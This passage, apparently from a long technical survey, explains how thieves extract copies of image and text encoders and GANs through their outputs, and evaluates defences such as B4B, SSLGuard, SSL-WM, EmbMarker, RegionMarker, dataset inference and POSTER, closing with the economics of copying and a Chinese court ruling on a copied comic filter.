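Here $\beta$ is the coverage that the owner considers too high, $\alpha$ is the noise at that point, and $\lambda$ keeps the curve flat below that point. With the main settings, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.8$ and $\lambda = 10^{-6}$, the noise grows tenfold for every 13 points of coverage. An account gets noise of about 0.0002 at 30% coverage, about 0.03 at 60%, and 1 at 80%.

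A thief could divide the pictures among several accounts so that none covers much. B4B therefore also transforms each account's vectors differently. It may multiply them by a matrix and add a constant (an affine transformation), shuffle the entries, insert constant numbers, or convert the vectors to strings of zeros and ones. A customer who trains a classifier on vectors from one account loses little accuracy, because the classifier learns from the transformed vectors. On CIFAR10, accuracy was 90.41% with plain vectors and 90.24% with an affine transformation. The binary version is the hardest for a thief to reverse, but it cut accuracy on house numbers from 75.47% to 68.42%.

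To combine two accounts, a thief has to send some of the same pictures through both and learn a mapping from one set of vectors to the other. Dubiński and colleagues tested this and the simpler attacks on a public ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with SimSiam, a self-supervised method. The thief used the InfoNCE loss. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR10, where guessing would score 10%.

| User | Pictures sent | Without B4B | With B4B |
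|---|---|---|---|
| Honest customer | the customer's own task | 90.41% | 90.24% |
| Thief, one account | 50,000 from ImageNet | 65.2% | 35.72% |
| Thief, one account | 100,000 from ImageNet | 68.1% | 12.01% |
| Thief, one account | 100,000 from LAION-5B, collected from the web | 64.92% | 40.96% |
| Thief, two accounts | 50,000 each from ImageNet | not tested | 39.56% |
| Thief, six accounts | 16,700 each from ImageNet | not tested | 26.62% |

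Results were similar for a second encoder of a different design. Constant noise was a much weaker defence. At a standard deviation of 0.1, it lowered neither the thief's nor the customer's accuracy by a full point. At 10, it cut the thief's accuracy to 36.32%, about as low as B4B did with 50,000 queries, but also cut the customer's to 65.11%. This is good evidence that noise tied to coverage distinguishes between the users in these tests. The strength of the noise is harder to interpret. Dubiński and colleagues chose their settings after observing that noise of about 0.5 reduces accuracy to the level of guessing, yet the customer who received noise of 10 still scored 65%. Perhaps they trained the classifier on noisy vectors in one test and not in the other.

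The thieves in these tests used simple strategies. In the second and third rows of the table, the thief who bought 100,000 vectors got a much worse copy than the one who bought 50,000. Since B4B adds noise progressively, the first half of the larger purchase was no noisier than the smaller one, and a thief who discarded the second half would have been back at about 36%. Stopping even earlier might have worked better still. If the service adds fresh noise to each answer, a thief could also send the same picture many times and average the answers, which reduces the noise without filling new buckets.

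With its main settings, B4B seems not to stop small attacks at all. A thief who sends 2,500 pictures can fill at most 2,500 of the 4,096 buckets, or 61%, and the noise would stay below 0.04, less than the constant noise of 0.1 that harmed neither side. StolenEncoder and the attack by Wu and colleagues copied small encoders with this many pictures, and the Clarifai copy took twice as many. B4B may still protect large encoders that a thief can copy well only with a great many varied pictures.

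The evidence on split accounts also depends on the thief's method. Dubiński and colleagues had each account use 10,000 queries on pictures shared with the first account, to learn the mapping between their outputs, and they observe that ten accounts of 10,000 queries each would have none left for the theft. But the accounts' transformations were affine, and with almost no noise, 2,049 suitable pictures determine the mapping between two sets of 2,048-number vectors exactly. A thief who used fewer queries on the mapping would have more left for the copy. Real vectors may need more pictures than this minimum, and the combined copies in the tests were poor, so the transformations do seem to cause trouble, though how much they would hinder a careful thief is uncertain.

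Honest customers with varied pictures are a harder problem for the defence. When Dubiński and colleagues lowered the acceptable coverage $\beta$ from 80% to 30%, the customer's accuracy on CIFAR10 fell from 90.24% to 88.1%, although CIFAR10 has only ten categories. Reducing $\alpha$ to 0.1 brought accuracy back up to 90.17%. Photographs of 118 dog breeds covered more of the space than CIFAR10 but less than the full ImageNet collection.

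A stock-photo agency that wants vectors for its whole archive would look much more like the thief. Going by measured coverage, 100,000 ImageNet photographs bring an account to the 80% mark whether the sender plans to search them or steal the encoder. Coverage also never goes down, so a customer who uses one account for several tasks gets closer to the penalty with each task. Customers with large archives or several tasks are probably among the service's best.

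Dubiński and colleagues acknowledge that the owner has to tune the settings and that this is hard to automate. They also suggest penalties other than noise, such as a higher price, a waiting time or a puzzle. A higher price seems most sensible for the photo agency, which could pay it and still receive accurate vectors. It would also raise the thief's bill, but queries cost only a few dollars per thousand, so the increase would have to be steep to deter the thief.

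### Recovering altered vectors

*BESA*, an attack published in 2025, weakens the defences that alter vectors. It uses the returned vectors to identify which kind of alteration a service has probably applied, then estimates the original vectors. The thief can add this step to existing attacks. Its developers tested it with plain matching, StolenEncoder and Cont-Steal against three alterations, alone and in pairs: keeping only the largest numbers, rounding, and adding random noise.

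The improvement was large on easy tasks. The largest reported gain was 24.63 points on MNIST, where the accuracy of a copy made by plain matching rose from 71.24% to 95.87% against rounding and noise combined. StolenEncoder's copy gained 16 points against noise on CIFAR10, from 62.33% to 78.59%, but only 5 points against rounding on ImageNette, a collection of larger photographs. When the service used an alteration that the attack had not prepared for, the gains ranged from about 3 to 18 points.

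The exact figures should be read with some caution. Plain matching without BESA, against a service that keeps only the largest numbers, scores 79.65% on MNIST in one set of results and 57.43% in another, though the two should be the same experiment. That 22-point difference is nearly as large as BESA's best gain. The developers also motivate their attack with a case from Liu and colleagues in which feature poisoning cut a copy's score from 78.12% to 42.07%. In that test the customer's score also fell, from 79.69% to 49.49%, so no owner would have used the defence at that strength. The results still show that owners can't rely on these alterations staying in place, much as Hu and Pang suspected of noise on images.

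*BESA* works on the vectors a service returns and does not change which pictures the thief sends, so it offers no direct way around a defence that monitors queries. Its developers suggest that owners limit how often each user may query and look for unusual behaviour. They expect the attack to remain effective when a service responds to suspicion by altering its vectors instead of refusing to answer. They did not test it against B4B, which alters vectors in this way, using noise that changes with an account's history and a transformation that differs between accounts.

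## Testing whether a suspect model is a copy

An owner may suspect that a rival copied its model when the rival starts selling very similar images or feature vectors. The rival will say that it trained its own, so the owner has to find something in the rival's model that an independently trained model would not have. The owner usually has to do this through queries alone, because the rival has no reason to hand over its weights.

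### Why classifier watermarks don't carry over

The owner of a classifier can plant wrong answers by training it to give a chosen label to each of a few odd inputs, such as abstract pictures. The owner keeps the list secret. With ten categories, an unrelated classifier would give one of these pictures its planted label about one time in ten. If its answers are independent, its chance of matching twenty planted labels is 1 in $10^{20}$.

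The owner of an encoder or a GAN has to put a watermark in the vectors or images the model produces. The watermark can't be a set of deliberately wrong labels, because an encoder has no labels until each customer chooses the categories, and no image is right or wrong for a GAN's latent code.

The mark must also pass into the copy. Someone who steals the weights file gets the mark with it, but an extracted copy is trained only on the victim model's responses to the thief's queries, and the thief doesn't know the secret inputs. Testing a mark on stolen weights therefore shows little about whether it survives extraction. One remedy for classifiers is to train the network to use the same internal features for marked and ordinary inputs. A thief who copies the ordinary behaviour then copies the mark too, but this method needs labels.

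### SSLGuard

In *SSLGuard*, Cong, He and Zhang (2022) describe what they call the first watermark for self-supervised encoders. It relies on two random directions in a high-dimensional space almost always being nearly perpendicular. For vectors of 256 numbers, the cosine similarity of two random directions averages 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{256}$, or about 0.06.

The owner starts with a finished encoder $f$ and prepares a secret key with three parts. These are a random vector $s$ of 256 numbers, a small network $G$ called the decoder, which turns a feature vector into another 256 numbers, and 100 verification pictures that all carry the same patch over 35% of their area. The owner then makes a watermarked encoder $f_w$, starting from $f$, and a shadow copy that plays the part of the thief's model. Each training step has three parts:

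1. The shadow copy learns to match the vectors of $f_w$ on ordinary photographs, as a thief's copy would.
2. The owner adjusts the patch and the decoder. For patched pictures, the decoder's output should point towards $s$ if the vector came from $f_w$ or the shadow copy, and at a right angle to $s$ if it came from $f$. For ordinary pictures it should be at a right angle to $s$ with all three encoders.
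3. The owner adjusts $f_w$ to reduce the loss

$$L_w = -\,\overline{\mathrm{sim}}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \Big(\overline{\mathrm{sim}}\big(G(f_w(x)), s\big)\Big)^2 - \,\overline{\mathrm{sim}}\big(G(f_w(x')), s\big)$$

Here $x$ stands for ordinary pictures, $x'$ for patched ones, and the bar for an average. The first term keeps the vectors that customers receive close to the originals. The other two make the decoder ignore ordinary pictures and respond to patched ones.

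To check a suspect model, the owner sends it the 100 patched pictures and runs the returned vectors through the decoder. The watermark rate is the share of pictures whose decoded vector has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with $s$. If the rate exceeds 0.5, the owner declares the suspect a copy.

Cong and colleagues marked three public ResNet-50 encoders, which their developers had trained on ImageNet with SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL (another self-supervised method). They then copied each one with 50,000 photographs from STL10. These are the watermark rates of the copies:

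| Copy | SimCLR | MoCo | BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, same photographs as the shadow copy | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-101, same photographs | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50, other photographs from STL10 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-50, mark made without a shadow copy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Without the shadow copy, the mark works on the watermarked encoder but disappears completely from copies trained on its outputs. With the shadow copy, the mark survives extraction, and customers lose at most about one percentage point of accuracy on the four downstream tasks.

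The test favoured the owner, though, because all the thieves used the same cosine loss as the shadow copy and photographs from the same collection. Cong and colleagues chose these because they made the best copies, but a thief could use a contrastive loss or pictures from elsewhere, and the mark might not survive that.

The evidence against false alarms is also thin. The original encoders score 0.00, but the owner trained the decoder to give that result on them. A better test applied each key to the two encoders that carried other keys, and all six combinations scored 0.00. If the method wrongly flagged 39% of innocent encoders, six clean results would still occur about one time in twenty. The 100 pictures are not 100 independent tests either, because they share one patch.

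Cong and colleagues tested whether a thief could remove the watermark by adding noise to the copy's output or cutting off decimals. The watermark survived unless the changes made the vectors useless. They did not report shuffling the entries of each vector. The decoder reads the entries in a fixed order, so applying the same secret shuffle to every vector would probably defeat it, and customers could still train classifiers on the shuffled vectors.

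### SSL-WM: checking through a classifier

A thief can build a classifier on the stolen encoder and sell only the labels. The owner then can't use SSLGuard, because its decoder needs the encoder's output vectors. *SSL-WM* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a watermark designed for this situation.

They train the encoder to give nearly the same vector to every picture that carries a secret patch, whatever the picture shows. If $\hat{x}_i$ is a patched picture, the loss is

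$$L = L_{\text{utility}} - \lambda \sum_{i\neq j} \mathrm{sim}\big(f(\hat{x}_i), f(\hat{x}_j)\big)$$

where $L_{\text{utility}}$ is the loss of the ordinary self-supervised training. Any classifier built on this encoder receives almost identical vectors for patched pictures, so it gives them all the same label. The owner doesn't need to know in advance which labels the classifier will use. To help the mark work on unfamiliar tasks, Lv and colleagues trained it on 8,000 pictures from several collections, leaving out the one they would use for the test.

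The check measures how varied the labels are, using Shannon entropy. Suppose that the suspect recognises 43 kinds of traffic sign. The owner sends sets of 1,290 ordinary pictures, 30 of each kind. The labels spread almost evenly, so each set has an entropy near $\log_2 43$, or 5.4 bits. The owner then adds the patch to such a set, and if all the answers are "stop sign", the entropy is 0. The outlier index expresses the drop on a common scale:

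$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{median}(H) - H_{\text{patched}}}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

Here $H$ stands for the entropies of all the sets, and MAD is their median distance from the median. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal the standard deviation if the entropies follow a normal distribution. An index above 3 counts as proof.

Lv and colleagues tested 22 combinations of encoder and task, in images and text. The index ranged from 3.67 to 99.45 for marked models and never exceeded 1.22 for unmarked ones, so the threshold of 3 separated the two groups. They also claim that an index above 3 means a probability of at least 99.7% that the suspect model is a copy, but their figures contradict this. Two of the 22 unmarked models scored −3.92 and −3.59, while under a normal distribution, values more than 3 from 0 should occur only about three times in a thousand. Negative scores don't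 cause a false accusation, but the index of an unmarked model could stray as far in the positive direction.

SSL-WM was designed to detect stolen weights, and Lv and colleagues leave extraction to future work. Its mark survived the retraining of every layer of a stolen image encoder for a new task, with an index of at least 21 in all seven cases. It may not survive in a copy trained on the encoder's outputs, because SSL-WM has no shadow copy and the SSLGuard mark disappeared without one.

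They also ran their own check on encoders marked with SSLGuard, and it failed on three of four tasks. SSLGuard was never meant to work through a classifier, and this result confirms that it doesn't. The result is not evidence of how well either mark works when the owner can see the vectors.

When a company sells its encoder's vectors, its paying customers also build classifiers on that encoder, and SSL-WM would flag all of those classifiers. The company would have to check the suspect against its customer list before accusing anyone.

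### Traces of the owner's training data

A model usually responds slightly differently to its training data than to new data of the same kind. Dataset inference uses this difference as evidence and needs no watermark, so it also works for models already released. The original version, for classifiers, measures how far pictures lie from the decision boundary, which encoders don't have. In an early attempt, Dziedzic and colleagues used an encoder's loss values instead, but the signal was much weaker than for classifiers, probably because encoders overfit less.

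Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models*, found a stronger signal by looking at the vectors of many pictures together. An arbitrator, who has access to the owner's private training pictures and to the suspect encoder, does the following:

1. Split the private pictures into two halves, $P_1$ and $P_2$, and get the suspect's vectors for both. Do the same for a set $N$ of test pictures of the same kind that the owner never trained on.
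2. Fit a Gaussian mixture model to the vectors of $P_2$. It describes the cloud of vectors as a sum of 10 to 50 bell-shaped clouds.
3. Calculate from the fitted model how likely each vector of $P_1$ and $N$ is, and average the logarithms of these likelihoods for each set.
4. Use a t-test to see whether the average for $P_1$ is significantly higher than the average for $N$. A p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence of theft. Otherwise the test is inconclusive.

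For an independently trained encoder, $P_1$ and $N$ are both batches of new pictures, so their averages should be about equal. For the victim encoder, the private pictures resemble one another more than new pictures do. A copy picks up some of this similarity from the victim's outputs, even if the thief never sent a private picture. The table gives p-values, each averaged over three trials.

| Encoder under test | Victim trained on CIFAR10 | Victim trained on SVHN | Victim trained on ImageNet |
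|---|---|---|---|
| The victim itself | $6\times10^{-82}$ | $3\times10^{-125}$ | $6\times10^{-14}$ |
| Copy made with CIFAR10 queries | $9\times10^{-7}$ | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| Copy made with STL10 queries | 0.010 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| Copy made with SVHN queries | 0.040 | $6\times10^{-41}$ | 0.0003 |
| Independent encoder trained on CIFAR100 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.075 |

The test flagged every copy in this table and none of the independent encoders, although 0.075 is close to the limit for an average of three trials. Shuffling the copy's vectors, padding them with zeros or applying a linear transformation didn't hide the theft. The arbitrator fits the mixture to whatever vectors the suspect returns, so their coordinates don't need to match the victim's.

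Copies made with fewer queries are harder to detect. Dziedzic and colleagues copied the ImageNet encoder 36 times, with 500 to 250,000 queries, and at most 14 of the copies had a p-value below 0.05. None of the copies made with 5,000 queries or fewer did. The reported value of $8.5\times10^{-21}$ for 10,000 CIFAR10 queries is probably a misprint for 0.085, since the neighbouring p-values are much higher. Most of the copies the test missed were probably poor ones, so an owner may not mind. But it also missed a copy made with 50,000 STL10 queries, which had a p-value of 0.063.

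Dataset inference detects whether the owner's data influenced a model, even if no one copied the owner's model. Dziedzic and colleagues define an innocent encoder as one trained without the private data, and they trained theirs on other datasets. If the owner and a rival trained on the same photographs from the web, the rival's independently trained encoder should look like a copy. The method therefore suits owners whose training data are private.

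Dziedzic and colleagues also directly measured how similar a suspect encoder's vectors are to the victim's, which Liu and colleagues had not done for StolenEncoder. The average cosine similarity was between 0.39 and 0.95 for copies and below 0.01 for independent encoders. That separates the groups clearly, but shuffling the entries of a copy's vectors lowered its similarity to nearly 0. Their other measure, based on mutual information, is robust to shuffling but separates the groups poorly. Against the SVHN victim, independent encoders scored 0.90 and copies scored 0.94 to 0.96.

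### A worked test with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that an owner applies dataset inference to 200 encoders on the market, of which 4 are copies. The arbitrator uses 5,000 private and 5,000 test pictures. Log-likelihoods vary from picture to picture with a standard deviation of 5, so the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

$$5\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{5000}+\tfrac{1}{5000}} = 0.1$$

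Suppose the true difference is 0 for an independently trained encoder and 0.2 for a copy. If the arbitrator measures 0.2 with a standard error of 0.1, the t-statistic is 2 and the one-sided p-value is 0.023, meaning an independently trained encoder would give a result at least this high about one time in 44.

With a p-value threshold of 0.05, the statistic has to exceed 1.645. Each of the 196 innocent encoders has a 5% chance of exceeding it, so about 10 will. A copy's statistic varies around 2 and passes the threshold 64% of the time, so the test catches 2 or 3 of the 4 copies. The owner therefore accuses about 12 companies, about 10 of which are innocent. A p-value below 0.05 doesn't mean that an accusation has a 95% chance of being right.

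A threshold of 0.001 requires a statistic of 3.09. The chance of accusing any innocent company falls to one in five, but the test misses 86% of copies. Using more pictures can reduce both errors. With 20,000 pictures of each kind, the standard error falls to 0.05, a copy's statistic varies around 4, and the test catches 82% of copies at the same threshold.

More pictures don't help if the comparison is biased. Suppose the test pictures came from a slightly different source, so that even innocent encoders show a true difference of 0.1. With 20,000 pictures, their test statistics vary around 2, and 14% of them pass the strict threshold. The owner would accuse about 27 innocent companies, and each accusation would look highly significant. To avoid this kind of bias, Dziedzic and colleagues mixed and re-split the SVHN pictures before using them, because the official training and test sets differ.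 An arbitrator therefore needs to check the owner's choice of test pictures.

### Marks in image generators

The owner of a GAN can train it to draw a logo when it receives a secret input. Ong, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Generative Adversarial Networks from Ambiguity Attacks*, did this for three kinds of GAN. For a generator that starts from a latent code $z$, the secret input is

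$$x_w = z \odot b + c\,(1-b)$$

where $b$ is a list of zeros and ones, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The formula keeps some entries of the code and sets the others to a constant $c$. An extra loss term makes the generator's output for $x_w$ match its ordinary picture with a logo stamped on it. For GANs that take a picture as input, a patch of noise on the picture triggers the logo.

"Protecting Intellectual Property of Generative Adversarial Networks from Ambiguity Attacks" describes training a generator to add a logo to its images when given special inputs, and to carry a hidden message in its weights. The generator's normalisation layers multiply each channel by a scaling factor, and training makes each factor positive or negative to encode the message. The smallest generator in the paper has 448 such channels, enough for 56 letters. The owner would first use the logo to collect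 evidence through the suspect's interface, then ask the authorities for access to the weights.

Ong and colleagues designed these marks to survive attempts to remove them from a stolen network and to withstand false counter-claims. Neither mark should pass into a copy trained from samples. Hu and Pang's thief never uses the victim's latent codes, so the code that triggers the logo in the victim should not trigger it in the copy. The copy also starts from random weights, and nothing in its training would make it reproduce the signs. A thief who copies an image-translation GAN with ordinary photographs never sees the logo either.

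Another approach is to train the generator to put an invisible mark in every image. *Wide Flat Minimum Watermarking for Robust Ownership Verification of GANs* (2023) describes an owner who does this and later checks for the mark in images from the suspect's service or the internet. The owner needs neither the suspect model's weights nor a secret input. The paper considers a thief who may modify the stolen model or process the images to try to remove the mark. The mark could also carry over to a copy trained on the generator's images, because every image the thief collects contains it. That depends on how well the new generator learns faint patterns, and the wavelet results of Mi and colleagues suggest that copied GANs lose fine detail.

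Hu and Pang tested their 2025 detector on copies trained from samples. A detector that needs no watermark has to rely on features that the copy shares with its victim. Hu and Pang found in 2021 that copies exaggerate the victim's biases, which could be one such feature. It would be weak evidence alone, because an independent GAN trained on similar photographs may also produce too many of the common kinds of picture.

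### Marks that a thief can forge

A thief accused of copying a model can respond by forging an ownership mark. Ong and colleagues showed how easy this is with an older scheme for hiding a message in the weights, where the owner multiplies the weights by a secret matrix and reads the message from the result. They took two trained GANs and, without changing the weights, calculated a new matrix that produced a message of their choice. Like the real message, the forged one had no wrong bits.

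The forgery works because the forger can choose the key after seeing the model. For each bit, the forger needs only one row of numbers whose product with the weights has the right sign, and infinitely many such rows exist. Ong's sign-based watermark avoids this because reading it requires no key.

Lv and colleagues found a similar weakness in an earlier watermark for encoders. The watermark makes classifiers built on the encoder mislabel pictures that contain a patch, but an attacker can calculate a patch that does the same to an unmarked encoder. The patches that Lv and colleagues forged produced wrong labels 92% of the time on average, enough to support a false claim of ownership.

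SSLGuard partly addresses rival ownership claims. When Cong and colleagues added a second mark to a marked encoder, both marks remained readable. In a dispute, the true owner could produce an earlier version without the thief's mark, while the thief could not produce one without the owner's. But a forger probably doesn't need to change the encoder. They could train a new patch and decoder on the finished encoder until the decoder returned a vector they had chosen, and this key would also work on the owner's encoder. Cong and colleagues tested keys made for one encoder against other encoders, which does not test for this kind of forgery. The simplest protection is for the owner to deposit the key with a third party before selling access, though it is unclear how much weight a court would give the deposit.

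### Watermarks for text vectors

Text encoders allow a more direct approach, because the owner can put the mark into the vectors that the thief buys. Peng and colleagues did so in EmbMarker (2023). The owner secretly picks some words of moderate frequency and a target vector $e_t$. If a customer's text contains these words, the service mixes the target into its vector $e$:

$$e' = \frac{(1-\mu)\,e + \mu\,e_t}{\lVert (1-\mu)\,e + \mu\,e_t \rVert}$$

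The owner's service shifts the vectors of texts that contain certain words toward a target vector. A thief who sends millions of ordinary texts will send many that contain those words, so the copy learns the same shift. To test a suspect service, the owner sends it texts with and without the words and checks whether the vectors of texts with them lie closer to the target. Because the mark is designed to pass into copies, the owner does not need a shadow copy.

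Other researchers soon found ways to remove it. *RegionMarker* (2025), by Yang, Cheng and colleagues, traces these attacks and the defences that followed, and adds its own scheme. An attack called CSE groups the purchased vectors into clusters and removes the directions shared by suspicious ones. This defeats EmbMarker, so Shetty and colleagues, who devised the attack, proposed WARDEN, which uses several sets of words and several targets. EspeW changes only some of the entries in each vector. Both still depend on trigger words, so a thief can escape by paraphrasing the texts. WET avoids trigger words by multiplying every vector by a secret matrix, which the owner reverses during the check. The reversal fails if the thief moves or deletes entries, because it needs them in their original order.

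RegionMarker uses regions of meaning instead of trigger words. The owner compresses the vectors to a few dimensions, divides this space into regions with random planes, and secretly picks some of the regions. When a text falls into a chosen region, the owner mixes that region's target vector into the text's vector. A rewritten text has nearly the same meaning, so it usually stays in the same region.

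Yang and colleagues copied text encoders protected by each scheme and tested the copies on film reviews. The table gives the p-values, and a value below 0.05 counts as a successful detection.

| What the thief does | WARDEN | EspeW | WET | RegionMarker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | < 0.0001 | < $10^{-10}$ | < $10^{-10}$ | < 0.0001 |
| CSE | < 0.02 | < $10^{-11}$ | < $10^{-10}$ | < 0.05 |
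| Rewrites texts with GPT-4o mini | > 0.25 | > 0.83 | < $10^{-10}$ | < 0.00001 |
| Moves all entries by 100 places | < 0.001 | < 0.003 | > 0.46 | < 0.003 |
| Deletes some entries | < 0.00001 | < 0.001 | fails | < 0.004 |

Only RegionMarker passed every test in a comparison run by its own developers. CSE also makes the copies less useful to the thief, cutting the accuracy of classifiers built on them from about 93% to between 86% and 89%. Rewriting the texts lowered accuracy by about one point at most.

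RegionMarker bases its verdict on the smallest p-value among all the regions. This makes accusations easier, although Yang and colleagues call it conservative. If the owner tested ten regions and the tests were independent, an innocent model would have a $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40%, chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.05. The usual correction divides the threshold by the number of regions, which gives 0.005 for ten regions, so a result just under 0.05 after CSE would no longer count.

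The texts of one region also resemble one another in meaning, so an encoder that is not a copy might still place them closer to the target text than it places other texts. Trigger words spread across all subjects carry less of this risk. The owner would have to run the check on several encoders that are not copies to see how often it wrongly flags one.

### Rotated vectors and a test without a mark

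A thief can also rotate, scale or shift all the vectors that its copy returns, and customers who train on the altered vectors hardly notice. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) show algebraically in *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection* that this defeats EmbMarker and WET. In the simplest case, the thief multiplies every vector by −1. Texts with trigger words, which were closer to the target than other texts, are then further away by the same amount.

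Yang and colleagues, however, found that EmbMarker survives moving the entries of each vector to new positions, which is a kind of rotation. The findings probably differ because the two groups assume different checks. Zhang and colleagues compare the suspect's vectors with a target vector that the owner stored earlier, and their algebra is correct for that check. An owner can avoid the problem by querying the suspect model with the target text, because the vector it returns is rotated along with the rest and the similarities stay the same.

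Zhang and colleagues propose a test without any mark, called POSTER. The owner sends the same 5,000 inputs to the victim and the suspect, giving vectors $q_i$ and $p_i$, and finds the scaling $\alpha$, rotation $R$ and shift $d$ that bring the two sets closest together. What remains is the score:

$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\lVert \alpha R\,p_i + d - q_i\rVert^2$$

A low score suggests a copy. To judge how low is low enough, the owner also measures the distance from the suspect's aligned vectors to those of $M$ innocent reference models. With the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of these distances, the test statistic is

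$$t = \frac{\mu - s}{\sigma/\sqrt{M}}$$

and a p-value of 0.001 or less counts as proof. Zhang and colleagues used three reference models. For six unaltered copies of image and text encoders, trained from outputs, they report $t$ between 24 and 179 and p-values between 0.001 and 0.00003.

The statistic tests whether the average distance of all possible reference models equals $s$, but an innocent suspect will rarely match the average exactly. With enough reference models, the test would label an encoder a copy even if it were only slightly closer than average. The owner needs to know whether $s$ is unusual for a single innocent model, which means dividing by $\sigma\sqrt{1+1/M}$ instead. With three reference models, this halves every $t$. The p-values then range from about 0.0001 to 0.007, and only one of the six copies meets the threshold of 0.001. Even with the original formula, the copy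 tested on film reviews has a p-value of 0.0018, which the published table gives as 0.001.

The alignment biases the test against the suspect. As the formulas stand, the owner fits the rotation to the victim's vectors, then uses the same rotation to measure the distance to the reference models. A rotation of text vectors with 1,536 entries has more than a million adjustable numbers, so it can bring even an unrelated encoder somewhat closer to the victim, without a comparable effect for the references. Fitting a separate rotation for each reference model would remove this bias with little extra work, since the owner already has all the vectors.

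## What owners lose, and what law and contract protect

A test that identifies a copy is useful to an owner only if the copying did some harm and some law forbids it. Neither is obvious for generators and encoders, because many copies are worse than models that are free to download, and the copier often does only what any paying customer does.

### What a copy takes from its owner

A copied encoder can compete with its owner on any task for which customers want vectors, including tasks the owner has never heard of, whereas a copied classifier competes on only one. The copier can sell vectors to the same customers without having paid for the training data. However, the copy would be weakest on the tasks where vectors are most valuable. In the re-run by Wu and colleagues, StolenEncoder's copy kept less than half of the victim's accuracy on bird species and dishes.

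Someone can copy a generator without ever dealing with its owner. If a company advertises a face generator by posting 50,000 sample faces, anyone can download them without an account and use them to train a copy. The owner then has no query log to search, no payment record, and no contract that the copier has broken.

For some owners, the data are worth more than the model. Suppose a company pays artists to draw comic versions of thousands of faces and trains a filter on the drawings. A rival who copies the filter gets the artists' style without seeing the drawings. A copied GAN also approximates the distribution of the owner's training photographs. That doesn't by itself reveal any one photograph, so this loss is commercial, and the privacy of the people pictured is a separate matter.

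Owners also cannot enforce their rules on a private copy. A service that animates faces can refuse a photograph of a politician and close the account of a customer who keeps trying. These controls are in the software around the generator, so a copy trained on the generator's images has none of them. Free deepfake programs are already easy to download, so a copy adds harm mainly when the original is clearly better than they are.

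Finally, an attacker can use a copy to search for images that the original encoder will map to the wrong vectors. They can test thousands on the copy, unobserved, and send only the most promising to the original. Any image that fools the original would also affect the classifiers that customers have built on its vectors. This method works only if the copy's vectors are close to the original's.

### Free encoders and cheap ones

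Hardly anyone needs to steal a general-purpose encoder, because companies have released their own. In February 2025 Google released SigLIP 2, which matches images with text as CLIP does. In August Meta released DINOv3, an image encoder trained without labels on about 1.7 billion images, under a licence that allows commercial use. For text, Alibaba released Qwen3-Embedding in June 2025, and in September Google released EmbeddingGemma, which is small enough to run on a phone.

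Other encoders are available only through an interface. OpenAI, Cohere and Google sell text vectors this way, though Google also gives some models away. In 2025 OpenAI charged $0.13 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) for the larger of its two current text encoders, and Google charged $0.15 for its Gemini embedding model.

At those prices, the fee is rarely a reason to copy an encoder. A company whose search engine answers a million questions a day, each 20 tokens long, would pay OpenAI $2.60 a day, or about $950 a year, which is less than the cost of running the copy on a server with a graphics card. Vectors for pictures have cost more. At the price Clarifai charged Liu and colleagues, a million pictures would cost $3,200, which would give a company good reason to run its own encoder. But it could use DINOv3 instead of stealing one.

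Copying makes more sense for a customer with a large archive of vectors. Vectors from different encoders can't be compared, so a customer who switches encoders because the provider raises its price or retires the model has to encode the whole archive again. OpenAI, for example, switched off its first generation of embedding models in January 2024 and offered to cover the cost of re-encoding. A customer with an archive already holds the texts and their vectors, and could use them to train a substitute for new questions. Tamber and colleagues' copy of Cohere's encoder handled new questions with little loss.

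Copying could also be worthwhile when the owner trained on pictures nobody else has, such as pictures of microscope slides or factory defects, because there may be no free encoder nearly as good. The thief would still need varied pictures of the same kind to send as queries, and these may be almost as scarce as the owner's.

### GANs after diffusion

GANs are still used, although diffusion models now make most generated images. According to *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026), diffusion models often need a lot of compute to run, so distilling them into GANs has become common. A GAN makes an image in a single pass. *ROAD* (2026) describes a one-step version of SDXL, an open text-to-image model, trained with a GAN loss alone. Earlier methods mostly combined several losses and several training stages. The one-step model reached an FID of 11.03, better than every method in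 the paper's comparison.

GANs are also still used for narrow subjects where output must be fast. *No Distillation Needed* (2026), on generating talking heads in real time, says that GANs remain particularly strong on structured subjects and with limited training data. In *AI-Powered Real-Time VFX for Mobile*, Lee, Li and Lin (2025) presented fire and water effects that combine a GAN with a conventional particle system. The effects run in real time on the latest iPhones and on six-year-old Android phones, and the examples came from TikTok.

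An effect that runs on a phone presumably has its weights stored there too, so a thief can try to pull the file out of the app instead of training a copy. Copying a generator that runs on the owner's servers still requires extraction through its outputs. Mi and colleagues copied paid cartoon filters this way, with 2,000 pictures each. Extraction is most worthwhile for such generators because the customer pays far more for each translated picture than for a text vector, and the owner's drawings may be impossible to get.

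### The copied comic filter

A Chinese court has ruled on the theft of an image model for phones. Douyin, TikTok's sister app in China, launched a filter on 15 June 2020 that turned users' faces into comic characters in real time. Seven weeks later, Yiruike added a very similar girl-comic filter to its camera app, B612. Douyin sued for more than 5 million yuan, won, and won again on appeal in March 2025.

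The Beijing Intellectual Property Court protected the model under a general clause of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, not under copyright law, according to China IP Law Update's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court*. It held that the architecture and parameters were a competitive interest because Douyin had invested in artists' drawings, matching photographs and training. The Supreme People's Court later included the case in a list meant to help Chinese courts decide similar cases consistently, translated in China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025*.

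The judges asked whether Yiruike could have obtained the model, how similar the two models were internally, and whether Yiruike could show that it had developed its own. The architectures and the values in the convolutional layers were nearly the same, and Yiruike produced no evidence of substantial differences. The court concluded that Yiruike had very probably used Douyin's model directly.

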